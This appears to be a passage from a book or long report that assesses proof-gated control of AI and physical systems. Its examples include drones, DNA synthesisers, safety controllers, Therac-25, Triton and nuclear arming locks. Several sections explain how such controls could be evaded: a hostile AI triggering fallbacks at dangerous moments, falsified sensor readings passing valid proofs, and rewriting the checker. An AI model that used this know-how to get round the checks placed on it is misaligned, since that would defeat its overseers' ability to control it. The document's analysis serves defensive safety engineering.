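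Their main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, to plan routes on grid maps. Without the module, it succeeded on 90% of attempts on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. With the module, it succeeded every time. The module returned each illegal move to the AI with an explanation and let it try again. The experiment therefore tested refusal with feedback on a problem where delay does no harm, and it provides little evidence about replacing commands in a moving vehicle.

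### A drone near a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross. Its position sensor puts the boundary 100 metres away, with an error of at most 5 metres. The drone can slow down by at least 3 metres per second every second, and it takes up to half a second to start braking.

The constraint must require the drone to have enough room to stop before the boundary, just as the cloud-computing contract kept enough money to shut down. Requiring only that the drone be on the right side of the boundary would allow it to be 10 metres away at this speed, when it could no longer avoid crossing.

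| Part of the safety margin | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 15² ÷ (2 × 3) | 37.5 m |
| Delay before braking | 15 × 0.5 | 7.5 m |
| Position error | Largest error | 5 m |
| Total | | 50 m |

The drone therefore has 50 metres to spare, so at 15 metres per second a proof can permit about 3.3 seconds of flight after the sensor reading. If finding and checking the proof takes one second, about 2.3 seconds remain. When that time runs out, the control step must brake unless the checker has accepted a new proof.

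In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify a more general version of this calculation for ground robots. Their proof covers curved paths and leaves speed, braking power and delay as symbols, so a device could insert its own values without a new proof. It also allows for a robot that speeds up during the delay. If the drone could accelerate at 3 metres per second every second during that half-second, the distance to allow for the delay would rise from 7.5 to 15.75 metres, because the drone would travel further and then have more speed to lose.

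Now suppose an attacker falsifies the position reading by 60 metres. The sensor still shows 100 metres, but the boundary is only 40 metres away. The proof is unchanged and every step is still valid, so the checker accepts it. The drone crosses the boundary after 2.7 seconds. The control step relies on the same reading, so it starts to act only when the drone is 10 metres past the boundary, and the drone stops about 55 metres past it. Even braking at once would not have prevented the crossing, since the drone needed 45 metres to stop. The proof established only that the drone would stay inside the boundary if the position error was at most 5 metres.

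### When refusing a command is dangerous

If the Airlock refuses a booking, the money stays where it is. Refusing a command to a moving machine can be dangerous, because the machine keeps moving until the gate receives a better proof. If the gate cuts an aircraft's engines, the aircraft comes down wherever it is, and if the gate leaves the last command in force, the aircraft may fly into a mountain. The command to do nothing in *Governable AI* has the same weakness. The gate therefore needs a *fallback*, an action that it can take by itself and that engineers have already proved safe.

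In the system that Mitsch and colleagues verified, the fallback is braking. The robot may choose a new path only if it would still have room to stop, and it may brake at any time without a further check. If it finds no safe new path, it brakes along the old one, which is already known to be safe.

Stopping is not always enough even on the ground. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot can meet a basic safety standard and still "stop in unsafe places", such as just around a corner from an approaching vehicle. They also prove a stricter standard, under which the robot leaves other vehicles room to stop. A forklift moving at 4 metres per second travels 4 metres if its driver takes one second to react, then another 4 metres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The robot must therefore stop at least 8 metres away from it.

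As a fallback, a small drone with rotors might hover and then land, as long as it keeps enough battery charge. An aeroplane would have to reach a runway. If it burns 40 kilograms of fuel a minute and the nearest usable runway is 30 minutes away, the constraint must require a reserve of at least 1,200 kilograms, and the gate must refuse any route that would use this fuel for something else. The fallback also needs a landing routine verified to cope with weather, other traffic and damaged equipment, which is far harder to prove than a stopping distance.

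A hostile AI can trigger the fallback at any time by failing to supply valid proofs. It could ground a fleet of delivery drones this way without breaking any rule. It could also wait for the worst moment, such as when a drone is over a motorway. Engineers therefore have to prove that the fallback is safe when it starts from any state the constraint allows.

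## What an accepted proof says about the physical world

A drone can cross a boundary if its position reading is falsified, even when the checker has accepted a valid proof that it won't. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless hope for guarantees about the physical world. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". Their 2023 paper is titled *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*.

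### The argument that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro reason as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof from the theory's axioms.
2. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.
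5. Humanity therefore needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

In logic, a *model* of a theory is any situation, real or imaginary, in which all the theory's axioms hold. First-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists" applied to individual objects. Its completeness theorem implies that if a property cannot be proved from the axioms, it fails in at least one of their models. That model need not match the real world. Suppose engineers describe a drone's motors and steering but forget its battery. They cannot prove that the drone will reach its landing pad, because their axioms also fit a drone with an almost empty battery. The real drone may have plenty of charge. The proof is missing because the description is incomplete, and there may be no attack.

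Adding facts doesn't always make a true safety claim provable. Suppose a lock searches through ever longer proofs for a contradiction in set theory and opens only if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the lock stays shut forever. But set theory cannot prove that the lock stays shut, because by Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. By the completeness theorem, there is still a model in which the lock opens, but the search there takes more steps than any ordinary whole number, so no attacker could wait long enough.

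### Finite machines and very long proofs

A real lock has limited memory, so its search must eventually stop or repeat itself. For a single finite machine with a complete description, a true safety property always has a proof, because one can list every state the machine can reach and confirm that none is unsafe. That list can be extremely long. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

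A short argument can often cover every state of a machine without checking each one. For example, a 300-bit counter that starts at zero and always goes up by two never shows an odd number, because zero is even and adding two to an even number gives another even number, including when the counter rolls over. But engineers cannot count on finding such an argument. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that checking a fixed finite system is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists expect that some true properties of finite machines have no short proof.

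Finiteness weakens the argument when a design has to work at any size, such as a network with any number of devices. Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite model. A program can list everything that a given proof system proves, so any sound system must miss some statements that hold for every finite network.

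Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. A proof gate is less affected by this limit because it can refuse anything that arrives without a proof, and so gives up completeness. Omohundro makes a similar point about the halting problem, the result that no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will stop. He argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

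### When a missing proof means an attack

An attacker may be unable in practice to use a violation that exists. Anyone who happens to guess a 256-bit key can open its lock, so the claim "nobody can open this lock without being given the key" is false and cannot be proved. But a single guess has only about one chance in 10^77 of working. Engineers would have to prove instead that the probability of a correct guess is low. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such bounds among their research problems.

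The opposite error, in which an attack exists despite a valid proof, is more dangerous. It can happen when the attack uses something the model leaves out. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring ones. A proof about the chip's digital design could correctly show that the program has no instruction for changing those neighbours.

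So the inference from "no proof exists" to "an attack exists" holds only within the chosen model, and only if that model describes the machine completely. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that without explicit proofs, people must rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. But a proof about a physical device also relies on the evidence for its assumptions. Omohundro's later claim that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident is easier to defend. It doesn't depend on Gödel, and it is a good reason to design for verification.

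### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued against expecting physical guarantees from proofs, and Omohundro answered at length in the discussion below it. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to put into symbols. He gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out errors in its digital design, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

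Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that these laws break down only in extreme places, such as near a black hole. Other commenters disagreed, but even if he is right, the laws are far too hard to apply directly. One commenter argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure.

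His better reply is that engineers can prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. He mentions the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its energy is `E = ½mv² + ½kx²`, where `m` is the mass, `v` the speed, `k` the stiffness of the spring and `x` the distance from rest. The first term is never negative, so `x` can never exceed `√(2E/k)`. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds. A push from outside adds energy that the equation leaves out, so the limit no longer holds.

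Dickson also argues that perfect rules would be useless without data about the starting conditions. In 2024 Google scientists published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A safety proof doesn't always need that much detail. Like the Airlock's tool models, its model can be crude as long as it allows for everything that could happen. For example, an engineer who knows a drone's weakest possible braking doesn't need to know the exact state of its motors. But a crude model may rule out every useful action. In the discussion under *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. If the model had to allow that any message might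 persuade any reader to do anything, no message could be proved safe.

Finally, Dickson expects guarantees to cover only rough approximations "over short periods of time", because layers of uncertainty separate any model from the physical world. Omohundro pointed to bridges, some of which have stood for centuries. Engineers know the design rules and the conditions under which they hold, and a proof could show that a new design follows them. Another commenter answered that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful AI, and called for proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attacker.

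Someone still has to decide what goes into that specification. Omohundro cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial for a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but impossible at the level of basic physics. Omohundro conceded that engineers can't prevent physical failures, only put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. Bounding and limiting failures is a much weaker guarantee than making harm physically impossible.

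Events since 2024 have favoured Omohundro on theorem proving. He reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has now gone well beyond that. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon supply the models and measurements, and faster theorem proving does little to provide those.

### What chip verification achieves

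Chips should be a favourable case because engineers build them to behave digitally. A commenter familiar with hardware design reported that engineers formally verify only small parts of a chip and test the rest by simulation, often with random inputs. In one 2023 project, proving that a circuit divided numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. Omohundro replied that a proof is equally valid however long it takes to find, and that the tools relied on brute-force search. He expected AI to do better by formalising the designers' reasons for believing that a chip works. Even such a proof treats signals as ones and zeros and leaves out electrical noise and heat.

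Another commenter raised ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, as evidence that formal verification already works for physical systems. Researchers had verified part of it by 2015. A third commenter, who had read the researchers' paper, noted that the proof covered a simplified model in which aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, and that the researchers used simulations to analyse many of the problems they found. The work is useful verification of a safety system in real use, but an attacker would try to break its assumptions.

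### The case that formal verification is overrated

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks AI safety researchers claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as exact simplifies the problem, but the conclusions don't apply to the real program, which rounds them.

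Omohundro agreed that verifying such networks is probably impractical, but said that a gate only has to check the actions they propose. That answer does not apply to the more ambitious plan to replace the networks with proof-carrying code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code will match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also criticises the use of a world model. After researchers prove an AI safe according to a model, they still have to show that the model matches reality, so they have taken the safety problem and "just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem can still help, because a written model is definite enough for critics to attack and for a gate to enforce. How much it helps depends on the size of the model, which makes an enormous difference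 for DNA.

### Two rules for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser receives a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and makes the corresponding molecule. If it required a proof that the DNA was harmless to humans, the proof would have to cover every person and every use, since the same sequence might be harmless in a test tube and dangerous as part of a virus. Its axioms would have to connect the letters to their effects on the body. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A commenter on Dickson's essay compared it to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet.

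By contrast, a machine can easily check that no 50-letter stretch of an order appears in a list of known hazards. An order of 10,000 letters contains 9,951 such stretches, and a computer can look each one up in an index. Engineers could prove in advance that the comparison program works, so individual orders would need no new proof.

Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. He favours a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved, and hardware that can make only those. The 2023 paper called more broadly for biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans".

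| Rule | What the machine checks | What it would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match to a listed hazard | Letters against a list | Copies of known pathogens | Misses new pathogens |
| On the approved list | Letters against a list, or the board's signature | Anything the board has not approved | Delays honest research and relies on the board's judgement |
| Harmless to humans | Effects on every person in every use | All harmful DNA | Nobody knows how to prove it |

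The hazard list would provide real protection. Omohundro complained in 2024 that anyone could spend a few thousand dollars on a synthesiser with no controls on what it made, although the complete sequence of smallpox was public. A synthesiser with the list built in would block a direct copy of that sequence. An approved list would also stop a virus that an AI had just invented, since no board would have approved it. The board would make the scientific judgement, and the hardware would prevent anyone from bypassing it.

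### Sensors

Both lists concern letters that the synthesiser already has in its memory. A rule about a drone's position or a freezer's temperature needs a sensor, and the proof assumes that the sensor's reading is accurate to within some margin. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and propose comparing several sensors for consistency, having sensors sign their readings cryptographically, and developing a formal theory of how far to rely on the results.

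Redundancy works well against independent faults. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong once in 1,000 readings, and the device accepts any value that at least two agree on. Two or more sensors will be wrong at the same time in about three readings per million. Now suppose a fault in their shared power supply corrupts all three once in 10,000 readings. That fault is more than 30 times as likely to corrupt a majority of the sensors as the independent faults are.

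An attacker will look for a single cause that makes several sensors wrong in the same way. Three satellite-navigation receivers, for example, can all accept the same false signal and report the same wrong position. This matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that AI hardware use a verified GPS module to ensure that it runs only in permitted places. Adding a camera and a motion sensor would force the attacker to fool different kinds of instrument, which is harder but not impossible.

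A signature shows that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is correct. If someone warms a thermometer with their hand, the thermometer will sign the wrong room temperature, and the signature will be valid.

Accurate readings may not be enough either. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes proving that, "given correct sensor data", a car will do only what a formal model of responsible driving allows. A reader of the proposal objected that the road might be more slippery than the car had estimated, or that the software might misread the road's layout. More cameras won't help if none of them can measure how slippery the road is, or if the same software misinterprets all their images.

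### Where the objections matter least

Omohundro told Dickson's readers that he mainly wanted to use proof for "much more mundane things" than judging DNA or steering cars through cities. His examples include showing that a computation ran correctly and that software has no security holes. Rules like these depend mostly on facts already inside the computer.

The rule that nobody can log in without valid credentials depends on the credentials, the login program and the record of who has access. These are all digital, so a model can describe them almost exactly. A proof of the rule does not rule out a login with a stolen password, but engineers can state that limitation clearly. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest formally specifying the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task.

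Engineers can also prove that a secret key affects none of a program's outputs except the signatures it is meant to produce. The proof would not cover an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption, unless the proof's model of the chip included power consumption.

Spending limits also suit this approach, because money in a bank account is a record. If every payment has to go through the gate, a limit on recorded commitments is nearly a limit on actual spending, and enforcing it doesn't require predicting what the seller will do with the money.

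Geometric limits often depend on only a few measurable physical quantities, such as the drone's stopping distance. They are even easier to enforce on machines that stay in one place. If a laboratory robot is bolted to the floor, a steel stop can block its arm at the limit even if its sensor readings are wrong.

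## Industrial safety controllers and nuclear arming locks

The steel stop on a laboratory robot is a simple *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a machine from doing something dangerous. Factories and hospitals have relied on interlocks for decades, and many nuclear weapons contain coded locks that prevent anyone from arming them without permission. None of these devices checks a formal proof, but they all block commands, and engineers have had a long time to learn how they fail.

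### Separating safety from control

A chemical plant typically has two kinds of controller. The ordinary one runs the process, for example by adjusting a heater to keep a reactor at a pressure of 10 bar. A *safety controller* has its own pressure sensor and valve, and does nothing until the pressure passes a limit, say 15 bar, when it cuts off the fuel. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh generalize this pattern, saying that a rare "demand" on the safety controller should move the system into a *safe state*.

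Engineers try to design the system so that a broken controller also leads to the safe state. If a spring closes a heater's fuel valve whenever electric power is lost, a cut wire shuts off the fuel. This is safe for a heater, which then cools down, but not for an aeroplane in flight, which still has to land.

Separation also keeps the specification short. The safety controller needs no information about what the plant is making or why the pressure rose. Whoever chose 15 bar had to know a lot about the vessel and its chemistry, but could do that work once, before the plant opened.

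### Safety integrity levels

Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes what a safety device must do from how likely it must be to do it. The international standard IEC 61508 divides that likelihood into four bands, called *safety integrity levels*. The software company itemis lists them as follows.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
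|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose a safety controller develops, on average, one dangerous fault per million hours that its self-checks miss. Technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. (They call this a *proof test*, where "proof" means a trial, not a formal proof.) A missed fault stays hidden until the next test. When the controller is needed, an average of half a year has passed since the last test, so the probability that it fails is about `10^-6 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044`, which is in the band for level 2.

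The probability also depends on the proportion of faults that the test finds. PR electronics, which makes industrial instruments, lists this proportion as one of the main inputs to the calculation. If the yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for ten years, the probability nearly doubles, to 0.0083.

Now suppose the plant installs two such controllers, either of which can cut off the fuel. If 5% of faults have a common cause that disables both, the calculation has two parts:

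- common faults: `0.05 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.00022`
- separate faults in both controllers: `(0.95 × 0.00876)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00002`

Dividing by three gives the average over the year, since a double fault is most likely just before the test. The total is about 0.0002, in the band for level 3. Common faults account for roughly nine tenths of it, although they are only a twentieth of all faults. Without them, the pair would reach the band for level 4.

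These figures cover only random hardware failures. As itemis explains, nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a mistake in the specification or the software, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers develop a device at each level.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its software. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software to keep patients safe. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

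*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two software bugs in a radiation therapy machine. In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected the treatment settings within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software missed it. In Yakima, Washington, a different bug let the beam come on while the machine was in a position meant only for aligning the patient. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The earlier Therac-20 had related bugs, but its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents.

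AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 10^-11, without justification. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed to have made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe. AECL eventually added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, inspectors found no errors in the code for two other functions, but the code was so complex that AECL fitted independent interlocks for those functions anyway. An FDA official said afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that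 the new safety features would prevent future catastrophes.

Formal verification might have found both bugs, since they were errors in how parts of the program shared information. But in *The Therac-25* (2017), a review of what had changed in 30 years, Nancy Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, and proving that software meets a flawed requirement doesn't make it safe. An intense beam also overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose. A proof-gated machine that relied on those detectors could have approved even more radiation.

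### A simple controller that supervises a complex one

AECL's shutdown circuit could be much simpler than the software because it did only one thing. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, extends this idea to machines that need active control to stay safe. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a decision rule switches to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

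Similarly, the control step in Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock stops the cloud-computing jobs while the reserve can still cover the cost. A Simplex decision rule needs the same kind of margin, and it can return control to the complex controller once the danger has passed. Engineers have to verify the rule and the simple controller, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex one, which could be an AI.

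Simplex can protect a machine even from a hostile AI, as long as the AI cannot alter the simple controller, the decision rule or the readings they use. Industrial safety controllers depend on the same condition, which attackers violated in 2017.

### Triton

The target was a refinery that Hart Energy identifies as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. Its safety controllers were Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric. The attackers entered the company's ordinary computer network, moved to the plant's control network, and then reached the safety system. There they installed malware called Triton, which altered the controllers' built-in software while it was running. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), this gave them complete remote control of the safety system.

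US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. They alleged that the malware was meant to make the system operate unsafely while appearing to work normally (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). If it had succeeded, the plant could have lost its protection without anyone noticing.

Instead, the refinery shut down twice. The malware had bugs, and some controllers detected an anomaly and went into their safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* attributes the shutdown to a comparison of the code in redundant units. Redundancy and fail-safe design helped, but only because the attackers had made a mistake. The attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

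The usual calculation is of little use for estimating the risk of such an attack, because it treats high pressure and a failed controller as unrelated events. Suppose the reactor exceeds its pressure limit once every ten years and has a single controller that fails on 0.44% of demands. The calculation then predicts an accident about once in 2,300 years, but an attacker who can cause both events will cause them together. A second controller of the same design may not help, because the same malware can disable it. In the earlier calculation, the proportion of faults with a common cause would rise from 5% to 100%.

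An attack, unlike wear and tear, can also spread. Triton worked on one controller model running particular versions of its built-in software, so it could in principle have worked at any plant with the same equipment. Schneider Electric released a corrected version in 2018, but the FBI reported in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and keep track of the keys. It also recommends an alarm that alerts operators whenever someone turns a controller's key switch to "PROGRAM". A proof-gated device would need similar protection, because an attacker who could rewrite the checker could bypass the proof requirement.

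Leveson would stop using failure probabilities to justify safety decisions. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases safety decisions only on facts that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. A formal proof about a piece of software would suit this approach, but the approach would also require evidence that nobody could replace the software.

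### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. Its designers expected a hostile user from the start. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has pieced together much of its history from public sources, partly because designers of other tamper-resistant devices can learn from it.

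The original worry was about American weapons stationed with allies. Around 1960, US inspectors in Europe saw a foreign pilot in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

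The weapons laboratories at Sandia and Los Alamos developed a coded switch to go inside the warhead. In a January 1961 design, the switch interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right signal. The earliest locks were mechanical and had three-digit combinations. Later ones used electronic codes of up to 12 digits, and some codes only disarmed the weapon or let a crew practise.

A short code can be secure if the lock limits the number of guesses. At one guess per second, someone could try all million six-digit codes in less than 12 days. If the lock allowed only ten guesses, the chance of success would be one in 100,000. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists several types of lock with this *limited-try* feature, which locks the weapon after too many wrong codes.

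But a thief might bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. The early locks were fairly easy to rewire, so designers put later ones deep inside the weapon. They also developed a protective skin that causes irreparable damage when penetrated. A 1987 study that Bellovin quotes reported that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. A US admiral was more cautious in 1976, telling Congress only that the locks reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation.

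An enemy might exploit this protection to disable a weapon by triggering its defences. The owner can accept that risk because a disabled bomb is in a safe state and can go back to the factory for repair.

### Accidents and adversaries

A different set of devices keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating in a crash or a fire. The parts needed to detonate it sit inside a sealed *exclusion region*, which blocks stray electricity. Power can enter only through *strong links*, switches that close in response to a particular signal and are built to survive an accident. The region also contains *weak links*, parts that detonation requires and that are designed to fail early in an accident. One example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so a fire should disable the weapon before damaging the strong links.

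A single strong link should fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. The safety requirement is one in a million, so the weapon has two strong links. One closes only after a coded input from an operator, and the other closes only after the weapon has gone through the right kind of flight, such as the acceleration and free fall of a missile warhead.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently. If 5% of failures had a common cause, as in the example of the two safety controllers, the combined risk would be about one in 20,000. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* explains that designers therefore make the two sets of links very different.

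The operator's input is a *unique signal*, a pattern that damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. In modern designs it has 24 binary digits, and the link locks if any of them is wrong. Bellovin notes that the pattern is usually not secret. Secrecy isn't needed to protect against accidents such as fires, but a thief could look the pattern up, so the weapon also needs a permissive action link. An accident probability of one in a million is no evidence about what a thief could do.

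### Were the launch codes all zeros?

An arming lock gives no protection if everyone has the code. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, reported that this had happened with the Minuteman, the main US land-based nuclear missile. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, set the locks to 00000000 because it worried more about delays in wartime than about unauthorised launches. The launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in any other digits. Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks as defence secretary in the 1960s, was "absolutely shocked" when Blair told him.

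Ten years later, the military denied to Congress that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

In response, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 Minuteman manual that instructs crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions" and has no step in its launch checklist for changing them. He also cited Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. After that, a crew could enable its missiles only with a code that arrived with the launch order.

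Blair's documents strongly support his main point. The denial might still be true in a narrow sense, since the manual also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when a crew member turned a switch. The eight zeros may have been only the setting at which the panel released that code. But the crew had everything needed to send the missile whichever digits it received, so before 1977 the code could not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without orders.

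These locks controlled whether a missile would accept a launch command. The 2004 essay calls them permissive action links, but those control whether a warhead can arm, and these locks were not on the warheads. War on the Rocks says the purpose of permissive action links is to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. On a B-1 bomber on alert, for example, crews unlocked the warheads before take-off but still needed a separate code to use them. For the current Minuteman III, Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling the missile to cocking a gun. The crew must then vote to launch it.

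### Why these devices worked, and who resisted them

Safety controllers and arming locks check very narrowly specified conditions, such as whether the pressure is above 15 bar or whether a code is correct. The flight sensor in a warhead comes closest to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build launch conditions into hardware, but it can check only whether the weapon is flying as expected, not whether the country is really under attack. A permissive action link likewise leaves the decision to whoever holds the code.

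Guards and fences keep most people away from a warhead, so the lock has to stop only those who get past them. For a long time the US Navy did not use permissive action links at sea, because a submarine's weapons were unlikely to fall into the wrong hands and submarines had poor radio contact. Instead, it relied on procedures that involved most of the crew. By contrast, someone who buys a drone or a DNA synthesiser can take it apart in private.

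The arming locks also had a single owner, the US government, which paid for them, issued the codes and could repair any weapon that disabled itself by mistake. A company would probably be much less willing to buy an expensive chip that might destroy itself after a false alarm.

Even that owner struggled to get its own forces to use the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defence secretary discovered that many American tactical weapons still had no permissive action links and that some local commanders wanted those weapons.

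The military became more willing to accept the locks when it also benefited from them. Permissive action links let it disperse weapons in a crisis and still control their use. The 1977 change to the Minuteman happened because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two people on duty sleep, so the command needed a technical safeguard against the one who stayed awake.

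Operators don't always resist, however. Several hospitals added their own hardware safeguards to the Therac-25, and when AECL called one of them redundant, the users disagreed. Those safeguards protected the hospitals' own patients, whereas a proof check on an AI chip would mostly protect people other than its owner. Laws or contracts would have to give chip owners the motive that the hospitals already had.

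Rivals could also adopt arming locks without trusting one another, because a country gains from securing its own weapons whether or not its rivals do the same. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union as early as 1971, although the Soviets were not interested. An agreement to limit AI chips would be harder to sustain, because each side would give something up on the condition that the other side's locks were real.

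## Verifying a chip's design and trusting its manufacture

A proof-gated device runs its proof checker on a chip. The chip's design must be correct, and the factory must have built that design with nothing added. Engineers can now prove a great deal about a design, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. But the finished chip is a physical object with parts too small to see with the naked eye, and confidence in it still depends on microscopes, random sampling and rivalry between suppliers.

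### From instructions to transistors

Engineers describe a processor at several levels of detail.

- The *instruction set* lists the commands that software can use and how each one changes the processor's memory. An addition instruction, for example, adds two stored numbers and puts the result in a third place.
- The *circuit description*, in a language such as Verilog, gives the value that each one-bit memory cell in the processor will take at the next tick of the clock.
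- The *gate-level design* is a network of simple logic gates, which a software tool produces from the circuit description.
- The *layout* is a set of shapes for the transistors and wires. The factory turns it into *masks*, the stencils that print those shapes onto silicon.

A proof can connect two neighbouring levels. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, did this for the instruction set and the Verilog description of Silver, a simple 32-bit processor. Their theorem has the form:

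`for every k there is an m such that the circuit after m clock cycles matches the instruction set after k instructions`

The two numbers differ because one instruction takes several clock cycles, including some spent waiting for memory. The theorem's advantage over testing is that it covers every program and every stored value. Suppose someone hides a back door in a circuit description, so that a particular 64-bit number gives a program full control of the processor. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second might need 585 years to find it. The proof would fail straight away, because the instruction set doesn't include that behaviour.

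### A certificate for a small queue

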